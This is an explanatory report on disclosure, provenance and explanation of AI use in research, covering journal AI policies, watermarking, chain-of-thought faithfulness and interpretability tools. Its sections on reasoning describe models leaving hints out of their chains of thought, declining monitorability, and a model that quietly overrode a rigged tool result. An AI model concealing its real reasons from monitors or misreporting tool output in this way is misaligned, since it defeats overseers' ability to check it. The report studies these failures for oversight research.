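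Authors would describe their use of AI with 18 standard categories, from "idea generation" to "editing or rewriting". These would make papers easier to compare, but some overlap. In the earlier example, Okafor had a model label 2,000 speeches as hostile or not, and he could plausibly choose "qualitative data analysis" or "data creation". Weaver and colleagues ask for comments on overlap and ambiguity.

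They also ask whether authors who made no substantive use of AI should have to state this. At present, if a paper has no statement, its authors may have used no AI, used it only in minor ways, hidden a substantive use, or never thought about the question. A compulsory statement would remove most of this ambiguity, as it does for conflicts of interest, but would add paperwork and single out AI from other tools.

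The draft's examples of how authors could describe their checks may be its most useful part for anyone assessing a result. In a generic example, the authors write only that they reviewed and edited all AI-generated content. A more informative example specifies that Author A reran every analysis with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data. Some of those consulted consider this much documentation excessive, and the group has not decided whether to require it.

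### How much use goes undeclared

*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. He and Bu estimated AI use from the papers' text and found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They also searched the full text of 164,000 papers for declarations. Of the 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

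Measurement error alone can't explain the gap, but the gap doesn't show that nearly everyone broke the rules. Estimates based on writing style include language polishing, which some journals exempt. Authors may also have told the editor about AI use that the published paper doesn't mention. The BMJ Group asks about AI use when authors submit a manuscript, and authors declared it in about 6% of some 25,000 submissions in 2024. That is far more than 0.1%, but well below the share of researchers who say in surveys that they use AI.

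Disclosure has since risen quickly in mathematics. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Six percent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. AI use and willingness to admit it probably both grew, but these counts can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

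De Bie tried to narrow the gap by writing to authors. Over five days in September 2026, De Bie opened all 152 new arXiv papers in two areas of mathematics and recorded each paper's AI statement.

| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

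The share of papers that used AI for the mathematics could be from 35%, if none of the authors who didn't say whether they used AI did so, to 91%, if all of them did. De Bie emailed every paper's authors and had received 33 replies at the time of writing. Several authors promised to add a statement, but some refused to name the exact model they had used. De Bie recommends that authors name the models and the theorems or sections they used them for, and disclose any funding or early access from an AI company.

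### Who signs a proof that a model found

Mathematicians also disagree about who should be named as an author. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), Alper, Barany and colleagues, a working group formed after a conference in Leiden, hold that credit and responsibility belong to people and that the human authors alone answer for the correctness of the argument and the citations. They also ask authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and about 3,000 people had signed it by August, according to *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026).

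The AI companies have not followed it. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. In May, OpenAI published a proof about the Erdős unit-distance problem under only the company's name. A blogger credited the researchers who had prompted the model and checked its work, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026).

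OpenAI later gave a different reason for leaving individual names off. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness, but the system produced the mathematical arguments.

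Critics reply that this separates responsibility from credit, which authorship is supposed to keep together. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, one of the declaration's authors describes OpenAI's position as "all responsibility and no credit" and calls it extremely political. The post also points out that the ACM requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content, and that it does not allow collective authorship. OpenAI would therefore have to name people to publish in an ACM journal, but by its own account nobody at the company produced the arguments.

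Those who oppose AI authorship mostly rely on responsibility. COPE's position is that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies the same argument to agents that do research independently. They cannot be morally responsible for what they contribute, so the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose accurately what they did, and answer questions about the result. But this argument rules out an AI as the only author more clearly than as a co-author. A commenter on the Silicon Reckoner post observes that ACM authors already take responsibility for everything in a paper, including their colleagues' parts, and could do the same for an AI's. Four physicists tried a compromise in February 2026. They listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf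 of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

The list of authors matters less for transparency than this dispute suggests. Readers need someone to contact about errors and a description of what the AI did, and listing "OpenAI" or "Claude" as an author doesn't provide that description. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the community should demand documentation of exactly how OpenAI obtained its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians need this documentation to use the same methods on other problems, though they can check the proof without it.

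### Reasons to stay silent, and a case for not using AI

Authors who disclose that they used AI may lose readers' trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025) and found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task. The participants judged professors, job applicants and businesses, among others, so the size of the effect may be different for journal referees. The effect still gives authors a reason not to disclose, particularly if their competitors don't. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use, but this gives authors a reason to disclose only if they are likely to be exposed. Requiring a statement from everyone should also reduce the stigma, because authors who include one would no longer be a minority.

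The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, questions whether researchers should use generative AI at all. Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) makes non-use the default and requires anyone who wants to use the technology to justify it. The group considers environmental harm, exploited labour and the concentration of power sufficient grounds to refuse. It also has a scientific objection. Researchers now use models to classify text and annotate data, but the models are opaque and keep changing, and the group doubts how much confidence a finding deserves once the model behind it has been withdrawn.

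Before using AI, the lab's members should write down their reasons and look for other tools or a local expert who could help. The lab strongly questions using AI for hypotheses and synthesis, but allows some code generation if the researcher has set the design. It rejects heavy use of AI for any of its own work, partly because that makes it hard to tell what the researcher contributed.

The scientific argument applies mainly to closed models used as measuring instruments, for the reasons Michaelov and colleagues give. The ethical objections also apply to open-weight models, and disclosing that AI was used does not answer them.

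### Signed metadata

A mark can let readers know that AI was used even if the author doesn't disclose it. The most widely adopted system of signed records for images, audio and video is C2PA, an open standard maintained by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a diagram of a cell. The program writes a few statements about the file, such as when it was created and that a generative model created it. It adds a hash of the image, then signs the statements with a private key. The signature is a number that only the key's holder could have computed, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The program attaches the signed bundle, called a manifest, to the file.

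A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The hash won't match if someone has altered the image, and the signature check will fail if they have altered the statements. The software also checks a certificate that links the signing key to a company. When an editing program that supports the standard crops the diagram, it adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the reader can follow the file's history.

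The manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and many websites remove metadata when users upload a file. Text that an author copies from a chat window into a manuscript has no manifest. A valid signature shows who signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether they are true.

### A watermark in the choice of words

A watermark is part of the content, so it survives copying. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes an influential early scheme for text. Before the model chooses each token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, in the simplest case of equal size. The program adds a fixed amount to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual, so the model picks green tokens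 more often than it would by chance.

A checker with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. In a text of T tokens written without the watermark, about half should be green, with a standard deviation of √(T × 0.25). If 130 of 200 tokens are green,

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 4.2

Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score this high, but a publisher that screened a million unmarked texts would still flag about a dozen by mistake.

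Editing lowers z in the same formula. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens, the untouched half has about 65 green tokens and the new half only about 50. The total falls to 115 and z to 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unmarked texts reaches. The real drop is larger, because each changed token also changes the lists for the next token. A long text therefore tends to keep a detectable mark after light editing, but a thorough paraphrase or a translation usually removes most of it.

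The scheme can also change the model's answer. In the earlier example, "supported" had a logit of 2.0 and "unsupported" 1.5, which gives "unsupported" a 38% chance at temperature 1. If only "unsupported" is on the green list and the program adds 2 to its logit, its chance rises to 82%. A researcher who uses a model to label data would not want this watermark, and the label would be far too short for anyone to detect it.

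### What SynthID-Text changes

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), can avoid this distortion on average. It leaves the logits unchanged and chooses each token through a tournament. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each possible token a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1, with both scores equally likely. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

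If "supported" has a probability of 0.62, both candidates are "supported" with probability 0.62². When the candidates differ, each is equally likely to win over the run of possible keys. The chance that the program writes "supported" is therefore

0.62² + 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 × ½ = 0.62

which is exactly the model's own probability. The winners nevertheless have higher scores than chance would give them, and a checker with the key can detect this by averaging the scores over a long text. The full scheme uses many rounds to strengthen the signal. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, users rated watermarked and ordinary replies about equally.

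Word probabilities with and without the watermark match only on average over many keys or preceding texts, which could matter to someone testing replicability. Suppose a laboratory sends the same prompt 200 times, and the verdict is the first word of the reply. If the key and the preceding tokens stay the same, so do the watermark's scores. In the two-candidate version, "supported" would then appear about 86% of the time if its score is higher than the other word's, and 38% if it is lower. Dathathri and colleagues' remedy is to skip the watermark where the same preceding text has occurred before, but a customer may not know whether a service does this across separate requests.

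Both schemes carry little signal where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation, a formula or much computer code. Paraphrasing weakens SynthID-Text too. Image watermarks generally survive resizing and compression better than text watermarks survive rewriting, though heavy editing can destroy them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn off a text watermark of this kind, because it is in the code that chooses tokens, not in the weights. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

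### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the marking deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August.

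Providers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Those who use AI must disclose deepfakes and label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text does not need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A journal article with named authors and an editor will usually meet that condition, so the law adds little to the journals' own rules.

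The European Commission has had a voluntary code of practice drawn up to help companies comply. Under the March 2026 draft, providers would combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, since no single technique is reliable enough. In the cell diagram example, the watermark could survive a screenshot that removed the manifest.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose Okafor's paper has an accurate AI statement, and a detector finds a watermark in its introduction. A reader now knows that she used a model to label the speeches and to write some of the text. These AI-use labels can't show that the model also proposed the research question, or that she chose the third of three prompts. A decision record and run logs could show both.

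A label also cannot show whether 31% of the speeches really were hostile. Binkyte and colleagues cite an analysis that found 100 non-existent references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. An honest statement about AI use would not have corrected any of them. OpenAI openly says that a model produced the arguments for its ten results, but mathematicians can judge them by checking the proofs.

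## Explaining why a model gave a particular output

Even with an honest disclosure and a complete log, readers may not know why a model gave one answer and not another. Asking the model is the easiest way to find out, but its explanation may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Asked how, it said it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers found that it had instead run two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out that the last digit was 5.

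The school method does give 95, so the model's explanation is plausible. But it is not faithful, because it does not name what actually caused the output. A reader can judge plausibility, but testing faithfulness usually takes an experiment in which the researcher changes the supposed cause and checks whether the output changes. Researchers look for causes in the model's written reasoning, the prompt, the training data and the model's internal activity.

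### What the written reasoning leaves out

The standard test of whether a chain of thought is faithful is to add something to the prompt that may change the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. For example, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question and the model answers A. The researcher then asks it again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

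Some answers change by chance, so the score needs a correction. Suppose a model first answers A, B or D to 100 questions. With the hint, 40 answers change to C and 10 change to one of the other two options. If random changes are equally likely to go to any option, about five go to each of those two, and about five of the changes to C are also random. The hint therefore caused about 35 changes. If the model mentions the hint in 14 of the 40 cases, the corrected score is 14/35, or 40%.

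In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether their chains of thought mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

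Newer versions of the test use a second model as a monitor. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor sees the first model's chain of thought but not its final answer, and must determine whether something influenced the first model. The influence may be a hint in a science question, an instruction that rewards wrong answers, or a suggestion that favours the wrong side of a moral dispute. In other tests, the monitor must identify which theorems the first model used in a mathematics problem.

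These tests measure different things. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why the model gave an answer) from process (the steps it took). When a model needs to write out a long calculation to solve a problem, the text is a good guide to the steps. But following a hint takes so little work that the model can do it without writing anything down. A chain of thought can therefore reliably show how an AI analyst computed a regression, but not why it chose that regression.

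### Harder problems without visible reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) describes written reasoning as a promising but fragile way to oversee AI systems. Written reasoning is most useful for oversight when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, and models can now solve much harder problems by writing out their reasoning.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to Ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition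 student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It estimates that Astra has a 50% chance of solving a task that takes a person 15 to 40 minutes, though the true figure could be between eight minutes and an hour. The same researchers had forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

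In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models that predict ordinary text better before any further training are also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for whether a reader could detect a problem, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

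OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The trend is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the written reasoning to explain an output, because a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics internally can also classify a speech as hostile without writing down how it did so.

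Researchers can partly work around this by choosing a different model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

An outsider can't run a clean hint test on a service that returns only summaries of the model's reasoning, because the full reasoning may mention a hint that the summary leaves out. OpenAI's service returned only summaries when *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed providers' documentation in May.

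*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that the field track these failures with five indicators, one for each condition that must hold for a monitor to catch harm. Each condition depends on the one before it, so the earliest one to fail shows where the problem began. These figures would at least show researchers outside the company whether they should give any weight to a model's reasoning text.

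### Removing part of the prompt

The hint experiment gives reliable evidence about the hint itself, whatever the model writes, because the answer changes when the hint is added or removed. Prompt attribution applies the same idea to every passage in a prompt. The researcher removes a passage s from the prompt x and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer y:

A(s) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without s)

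If y has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. With logarithms, halving the probability always gives the same score, 0.69, whether it falls from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

Suppose Okafor's model labels one of her speeches "hostile", and she wants to know which part of the text led to the label.

| Passage removed | Probability of "hostile" | Fall in log-probability |
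|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| The opening greeting | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| The speaker's party | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| "My opponents are traitors" | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The insult matters most, as it should, but the party's name also has a large effect. If Okafor told the model to judge only the tone, the effect of the party's name is a sign of bias. A chain of thought could easily have mentioned the insult and left out the party.

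Removing one passage at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If the speaker calls the opponents traitors in two places, removing either sentence might lower the probability only to 0.88, for a score of 0.02. Removing both might lower it to 0.30, for a score of 1.10. Testing every combination is impossible for a long text, because 40 sentences have about a trillion subsets. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) instead removes random groups of sentences a few dozen times, then fits a simple model that gives each sentence a weight. The model adds these weights together, so it still handles repetition imperfectly.

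If the researcher removes the sentence from the speech but keeps the model's original chain of thought, which includes "the speaker calls opponents traitors", the label will stay likely because the evidence is still in the context. The researcher should usually have the model generate new reasoning for every run and compare how often it gives each label with and without the sentence.

Comparing frequencies also works for closed models that don't return probabilities, but it takes many more runs. Okafor would need about 30 replies to each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of telling a frequency of 0.90 from one of 0.60 in an ordinary statistical test, and about 15,000 to tell 0.90 from 0.89.

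Prompt attribution finds causes only in text that the researcher can remove, so outsiders cannot use it to test a hidden system prompt. If the speech is famous, the model may also have memorized the removed sentence during training, and the score will then understate how much the sentence matters.

### Searching the training data

The simplest way to look for an output's origins is to search the training data for the same words. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens within seconds.

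OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's reply that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. It uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To look up a phrase, it checks the middle of the index, determines which half would contain the phrase, and repeats the process on that half. Even with 4.6 trillion positions, this takes only about 42 comparisons.

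A match shows only that the model could have learned the words from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users against treating matches as causes of the output or as evidence that the output is true. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, so finding no match doesn't show that the idea is new.

A direct test of cause would be to train the model again without the document, which is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result from the model's gradients, which describe how a small change to each parameter would affect the probability of a text:

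influence of document d on answer y ≈ ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(d)

The last term is the direction in which training on d pushes the parameters, and the first is the direction that makes y more likely. The influence is large if the two directions agree. H corrects for how sensitive the training as a whole is to a change in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., Anthropic, 2023) applied an approximation of this to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For small models, the most influential documents tended to share words with the output, while for larger ones they were more often related in theme. This is some evidence that larger models do more than copy text. However, the estimates contain errors, and only someone with the weights and the training data can compute them.

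### Can anyone refute the claim that a model reasoned?

Providers of the leading closed models don't publish their training data. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) argues that this makes claims of machine reasoning unscientific by Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. In Mossel's account, a model that produces a lemma either reasoned its way there or reproduced someone's work without credit. The output looks the same in both cases, and outsiders currently can't check whether the training data contains a near-duplicate.

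He identifies four obstacles. Nobody outside the company can search the data, and an earlier version of the discovery might be in another language or notation. The model may have changed before anyone tries to repeat the experiment. Without the transcript, including the model's summaries of earlier chats, readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the scientists' prompts. And companies rarely report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved without AI, so nobody can assess how much the AI helped.

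Mossel therefore proposes that four things should be public before anyone accepts a discovery attributed to an AI system:

- T, the exact code used to train the model
- D, the full training data, in a searchable form
- A, the model's architecture and weights
- P, the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

He considers the data the most important of these and the transcript the easiest to provide. IBM's Granite models and the OLMo models already meet the first three requirements. The list doesn't fully address Mossel's fourth obstacle, though, because a log of the successful attempt doesn't include the problems on which the model failed.

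Mossel also worries about credit. When asked whether its result is new, a model may answer only that it found nothing similar, without claiming that the result is original. A user who then announces a discovery may be plagiarising earlier work without knowing it.

An incident from October 2025 fits this description. Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about. But the incident also counts against Mossel's conclusion, because Bloom refuted the claim of novelty within days using published papers, without access to the training data. Popper's principle requires only that some possible observation could contradict a claim. An earlier proof would contradict a claim of novelty, even if hidden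 training data makes that proof harder to find.

Some results are also very hard to explain as copying. Erdős posed the unit-distance problem in 1946, and specialists worked on it for 80 years before OpenAI published its model's proof in May 2026. A model could well have copied a minor lemma from an overlooked proof in an obscure document, but such a proof is very unlikely to exist for a famous problem. OpenAI has since published ten advances together, which makes this explanation even less likely. Mossel's evidence for retrieval is weaker. Two of his three cases, AlphaTensor for matrix multiplication and GNoME for crystals, were not language models, and the third tested models from 2024 on school arithmetic.

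Researchers can also test the general claim without seeing the training data. They can compare the model's success on newly written problems, or on results published after its training ended, with its success on older results of equal difficulty. A model that only retrieves should do much worse on the new ones. Mossel suggests comparing older and newly derived knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the question is unanswerable while the data stays hidden. The comparison needs care because researchers must judge which problems are equally difficult, and a new problem may need only a known technique.

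The reply doesn't answer his complaint about credit. A proof can be new as a whole and still contain an unusual step from a paper it doesn't cite. Only a search of the training data, or a specialist who recognises the step, would reveal the borrowing. Readers still need the transcript to see what the people contributed. Mossel's guidelines therefore make more sense as rules for giving credit than as a condition for calling the result science.

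### Tracing the calculation inside a model

With the weights, a researcher can look for the causes of an output in the model's activations. But a single activation is often involved in many unrelated ideas. Circuit tracing, the method behind the finding about 36 + 59, first translates the activations into "features", patterns that each tend to appear with something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. Researchers train a second, simplified model to imitate the original using only a few active features at a time.

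The researcher then gives the model a prompt and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logit of the answer. The result is an attribution graph, which shows features as points and contributions as arrows. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To test this path, they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

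That is strong evidence for one prompt, but circuit tracing often fails. The simplified model only approximates the original, and some of the original's activity doesn't fit any feature. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it can't explain why the model attends to those tokens. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph took a lot of work to read.

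Other tools are quicker but give less detail. The Jacobian lens estimates which words the activity in a middle layer is pushing the model towards, by averaging over many positions in many texts. Some positions add mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better at finding the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, like "Texas" in the example.

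### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers at Anthropic had no correct examples to train the tool on. Instead, they trained two copies of the model together. The first takes the activation at one token, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a short text describing it. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close, so leaving out something important lowers its reward.

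The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The pair began at 0.3 to 0.4, after practice on summaries of texts, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A text can score well on this measure without being true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

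The texts contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check this by comparing the text with the passage. They have no such reference for statements about what the model "believes", so they look for other evidence.

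In one test, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the tool's text did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had a smaller effect. This suggests that the reward described in the text was a real cause of the model's answers. A similar edit to a plan for a rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

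Another case could easily arise in data analysis. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An auditor comparing the report with the tool's output, as Bertran and colleagues' auditor did, would find the mismatch but not its cause. The text from the activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied on that answer. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on that text, confirmed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

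Researchers can also use the tool to trace a problem back to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model had inferred, on very thin evidence, that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

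### What interpretability teams now attempt

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has a full explanation of neural networks as its main goal. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together, as circuit tracing does. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to research it expects to help safety work within 18 months. It focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

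The change is partly due to the decline in visible reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate incidents where a model did something it shouldn't have, and those investigations often depend on why the model did it.

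Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Two leading teams no longer make a complete explanation of a large model's output their main goal, so outsiders probably shouldn't expect one any time soon.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons, a model's basic units, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Using neurons requires no extra training. In open-weight models, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

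### Using an explanation as evidence

The table for Okafor's speech suggested that party names were affecting her model's labels. She could test this by removing the names from all 2,000 speeches and labelling them again. If the share of hostile speeches fell from 31% to 26%, at least 100 labels would have depended on the names. She could report that figure beside her result, and a reader could repeat the test. Prompt attribution is the most useful kind of explanation for most research because it works on any model and measures the size of an effect.

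A chain of thought is better as a source of ideas about what to test. If the model keeps writing that sarcasm counts as hostility, Okafor may discover that she never specified in her instructions whether it should. She can then clarify them and measure how many labels change. This test is useful even if the text doesn't describe the model's real reasons.

Training data matters for claims about what a model can do. Suppose Okafor shows that her model's labels agree with human readers' labels on 200 speeches. If the readers' labels were already on the web when the provider trained the model, some of the agreement may come from memorization. With an OLMo model, she could check for this by searching the training data. With a closed model, she would do better to have people label new speeches.

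Internal activity is worth examining when changing the prompt can't settle the question. If removing the party's name doesn't change the labels, the model may still be inferring the party from the speaker's vocabulary, which Okafor can't delete without destroying the speech. With an open-weight model, she could look for a feature that responds to the party, suppress it and count how many labels change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained tools for several open-weight models, so she could also use the text these tools produce to decide where to look.

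## Results that can be checked without trusting the model

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed can grow without limit in a fluid whose flow starts out smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof was found by 10,000 AI agents running on a model that the public can't use. Outsiders can't repeat that search, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that only organisations able to spend on the same scale could reproduce results of this kind. But anyone can check the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

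Readers who can check a result directly, as with the pairs of primes that add up to 100, don't need the process that produced it to be repeatable, and they don't need to trust the model, its provider or its logs. Some checks reduce the need for trust more than others. Looking up a reference establishes very little, rerunning an analysis establishes more, and a formal proof check settles whether a proof is valid. Most claims about the physical world have no easy check.

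### References that don't exist

A language model generates references one likely token at a time, like all its text, so it can produce a plausible author, title and journal for a paper that doesn't exist. *GhostCite* (2026) gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, the machine-learning conference: "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. The researchers searched Google Scholar and the other main databases and found no such article. Other fabricated references mix real and false details. One combines a real paper's title with the authors "John Doe and Jane Smith" and a preprint number that leads to a different article.

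Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report that second example in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, the source of the figure that Binkyte and colleagues cite. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, ran its checking tool on 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff then examined the flagged references by hand. They confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of the papers scanned. Between three and five expert reviewers had read each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies the 100 cases.

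The true share is probably higher than GPTZero's 1%, because GPTZero lists only the cases it confirmed. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used an automated checker and found that about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were likely invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. Half of them were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the study.

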